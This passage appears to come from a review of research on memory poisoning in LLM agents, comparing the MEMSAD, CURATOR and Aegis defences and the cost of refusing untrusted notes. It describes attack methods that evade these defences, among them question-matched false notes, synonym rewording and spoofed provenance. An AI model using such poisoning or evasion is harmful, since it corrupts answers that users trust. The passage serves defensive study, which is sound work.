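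A true note may also lack authority, for example if the supplier really has changed banks but announced it in an ordinary e-mail. Trusted sources can agree and still be wrong, since both may be out of date. SMSR addresses the answers themselves, but its vote measures how widely the retrieved notes support a claim, not whether the claim is true.

### Testing notes before the agent saves them

In *MEMSAD*, Gowda (2026) tries to detect poisoned notes before they enter memory. The system retrieves a planted note only if it resembles the question it targets, so Gowda treats similarity to recent questions as a warning sign. A note's score is the average of its similarity to the closest recent question and its mean similarity to all recent questions. MEMSAD calculates this score for 50 harmless calibration notes and rejects any new note that scores more than two standard deviations above their mean.

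This threshold had a measured false-positive rate of zero, with an upper confidence limit of 0.4%, but unlike conformal admission, it does not guarantee a rate. The harmless notes in these tests were synthetic. In real use, a good note also resembles the questions that people will ask, so the most useful notes may look the most suspicious (own analysis).

Gowda's certificate covers any planted note that is closer to the targeted question than every calibration note is, by more than two standard deviations plus an allowance for calibration error. The targeted question must also appear among the recent questions and be reasonably typical of them. This question history changes over time, and the guarantee lapses if an attacker has shaped it by asking questions, even if the calibration notes are trustworthy.

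The proof also assumes that some calibration note is about as close to the targeted question as the threshold requires (own analysis). This can fail for a rare topic, where a planted note may be far closer to the question than any calibration note, yet score below a threshold set by notes on more popular topics.

Gowda also proves that an attacker who adjusts a note's features in small continuous steps cannot lower its similarity score without making the system less likely to retrieve it. But attackers edit words, and Gowda acknowledges that synonyms get around this result. A good encoder gives synonyms nearly the same features, so a note can change enough to pass the test while the system still retrieves it. Gowda replaced four or five words per note in three published attacks.

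| Access the attack requires | Notes missed, original wording | Notes missed, after synonyms |
|---|---|---|
| Writing to the memory | 100% | 100% |
| Sending queries | 60% | 80% |
| One interaction | 80% | 100% |

The middle column comes from the main tests, whose settings may have differed slightly. If the two columns are comparable, synonyms explain only a small part of the misses. They changed the similarity by 0.01 to 0.02, enough to hide a note only if it was already close to the threshold (own analysis). For the first attack, MEMSAD caught every note once the question history included the attacker's trigger phrase, but a defender would have to know the trigger. An extended version that also compares sequences of letters caught only 40% of the reworded notes in the last attack.

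### A gate that weighs origin against usefulness

Wu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Forget to Improve*, use provenance in a softer way than Louck. Their system, CURATOR, manages the memory of agents on small devices and gives every note the score

(estimated value − λ × estimated harm) / size in bytes.

The system saves a note from another agent only if the note's score exceeds a threshold. The harm estimate includes a provenance risk based on the note's origin, how often it has reinforced itself across sessions, and how much it resembles an instruction. The weights in this risk are fixed, so an attacker cannot shift them by sending more data.

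With four poisoned notes, the gate reduced the attack's success rate from 0.75 to zero. When the gate did not use the provenance risk, the rate returned to 0.75 because the poisoned notes looked useful. The full gate kept the rate at zero with up to fifteen poisoned notes, but the rate rose to 0.30 when the attacker could make fifteen notes appear to come from the agent itself. Louck's proof excludes that attack by assuming that labels are correct. Wu and colleagues' result is empirical and provides no certificate against other attacks.

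The gate accepts a genuine note from another agent because the note does not resemble an instruction and has not reinforced itself. But a plainly worded false statement, sent once, could share both traits. And since the score subtracts harm from value, an attacker who makes a note look useful enough might offset its doubtful origin (own analysis).

Wu and colleagues also tested two memory systems that link related notes. Attacks on them succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 75% for a plain store, because the links give a planted note more ways to appear in later searches.

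### Why ranking by provenance fails

Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, tested Aegis, a memory system made by Karunanidhi's own company, against poison that contains no instructions. The test used 120 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark about long chat histories, and added three short false conversations per question. One gave the user's number of playlists as 15 when it was 20. The 360 false conversations made up about 1.2% of the memory and reduced the share of correct answers from 0.850 to 0.300.

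Aegis checks every note before saving it. Its checks caught 83% of a standard set of hidden instructions but rejected none of the 360 false notes. A false sentence about playlists looks just like a true one, so a filter could not distinguish them without the correct number.

Aegis also uses provenance when it ranks notes for retrieval. It adds the note's similarity to the question, multiplied by one weight, to a trust value for its channel, multiplied by another. (Smaller terms cover such things as age.) Notes from internal channels have a trust value of 0.7 and those from untrusted channels have 0, so an untrusted note outranks an internal one if its advantage in similarity exceeds

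0.7 × trust weight / similarity weight.

With the original weights of 0.15 and 0.60, the required advantage is 0.175. The false notes repeated the wording of the questions and were 0.32 more similar to them than the genuine evidence was, so they outranked it. Accuracy was 0.317, which is statistically indistinguishable from the 0.300 without a defence.

Karunanidhi then changed the weights to 0.35 and 0.45, which raised the required advantage to 0.544. Accuracy recovered to 0.475. To find out why, Karunanidhi built two more versions of the memory. In one, untrusted channels carried the poison and genuine notes that were irrelevant to the questions. In the other, they carried no poison, only genuine notes with the evidence needed to answer the questions.

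| Contents of the untrusted channels | Accuracy, no provenance ranking | Accuracy, corrected weights |
|---|---|---|
| Poison only | 0.300 | 0.475 |
| Poison and irrelevant genuine notes | 0.317 | 0.700 |
| The evidence itself, without poison | 0.858 | 0.042 |

In the last case, the system retrieved the evidence for none of the questions. The 0.700 result is also inflated, because the ranking removed irrelevant genuine notes that would have distracted the model.

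Karunanidhi concludes that the corrected weights act as a ban on untrusted notes. In the tests with genuine untrusted notes, the system retrieved none of them. But in the first test, poison made up 8.8% of the retrieved notes, down from 20%, so the system still retrieved roughly 44% of it (own arithmetic). The attacker had worded the poison to match the questions, while nobody had done the same for the genuine evidence. A penalty that similarity can offset may therefore exclude honest outsiders' notes more reliably than attackers' notes (own analysis).

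### The cost of refusing untrusted notes

An agent that refuses all untrusted notes may miss much of what it needs to know, because that information may come from e-mails, web pages and other people's documents. Karunanidhi expects the loss to be proportional to the share of evidence that arrives through untrusted channels. If that share is a tenth, the agent would be unable to answer about a tenth of the questions it could otherwise have answered.

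Whether refusing untrusted evidence is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. In Karunanidhi's tests, attacks reduced an undefended system's correct answers by 0.55 per targeted question, while refusing untrusted evidence reduced them by about 0.82 per question that depended on it. By our own calculation, if attackers target one question in 100 and refusal stops them completely, refusal gives more correct answers only when fewer than about 0.7% of questions depend on untrusted evidence.

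That comparison treats a wrong answer as no worse than a missing one. When the corrected weights hid the evidence, the agent said it did not know in 96% of its answers. If a wrong answer is 20 times as bad as a missing one, refusing could be the better choice until roughly 13% of questions depend on untrusted evidence. A payment agent might reasonably accept the missing answers, but refusing would be a poor choice for a research assistant that gets nearly everything from the web. Louck's rule reduces the agent's usefulness less in such cases, because the agent can still read and report untrusted notes and needs confirmation only before it acts on them.

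Karunanidhi proposes, but has not tested, a quota that would reserve some of the retrieved places for untrusted notes and cap their number. The size of the cap would matter (own analysis). The system retrieves 15 notes per question, and three planted notes were enough to lower accuracy to 0.300, so a cap of three would have changed nothing. A cap of one would limit the damage, but a planted note worded like the question would usually take the only untrusted place ahead of genuine evidence.

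A cap could still provide the limit that SMSR's bound requires. If at most one of the 20 candidates comes from an untrusted channel, an attacker confined to such channels can get at most one poisoned note into the vote. The bound of 0.104 then applies however many notes the attacker writes, provided that the origin labels are correct and the system answers only when a majority of the runs agree (own analysis).
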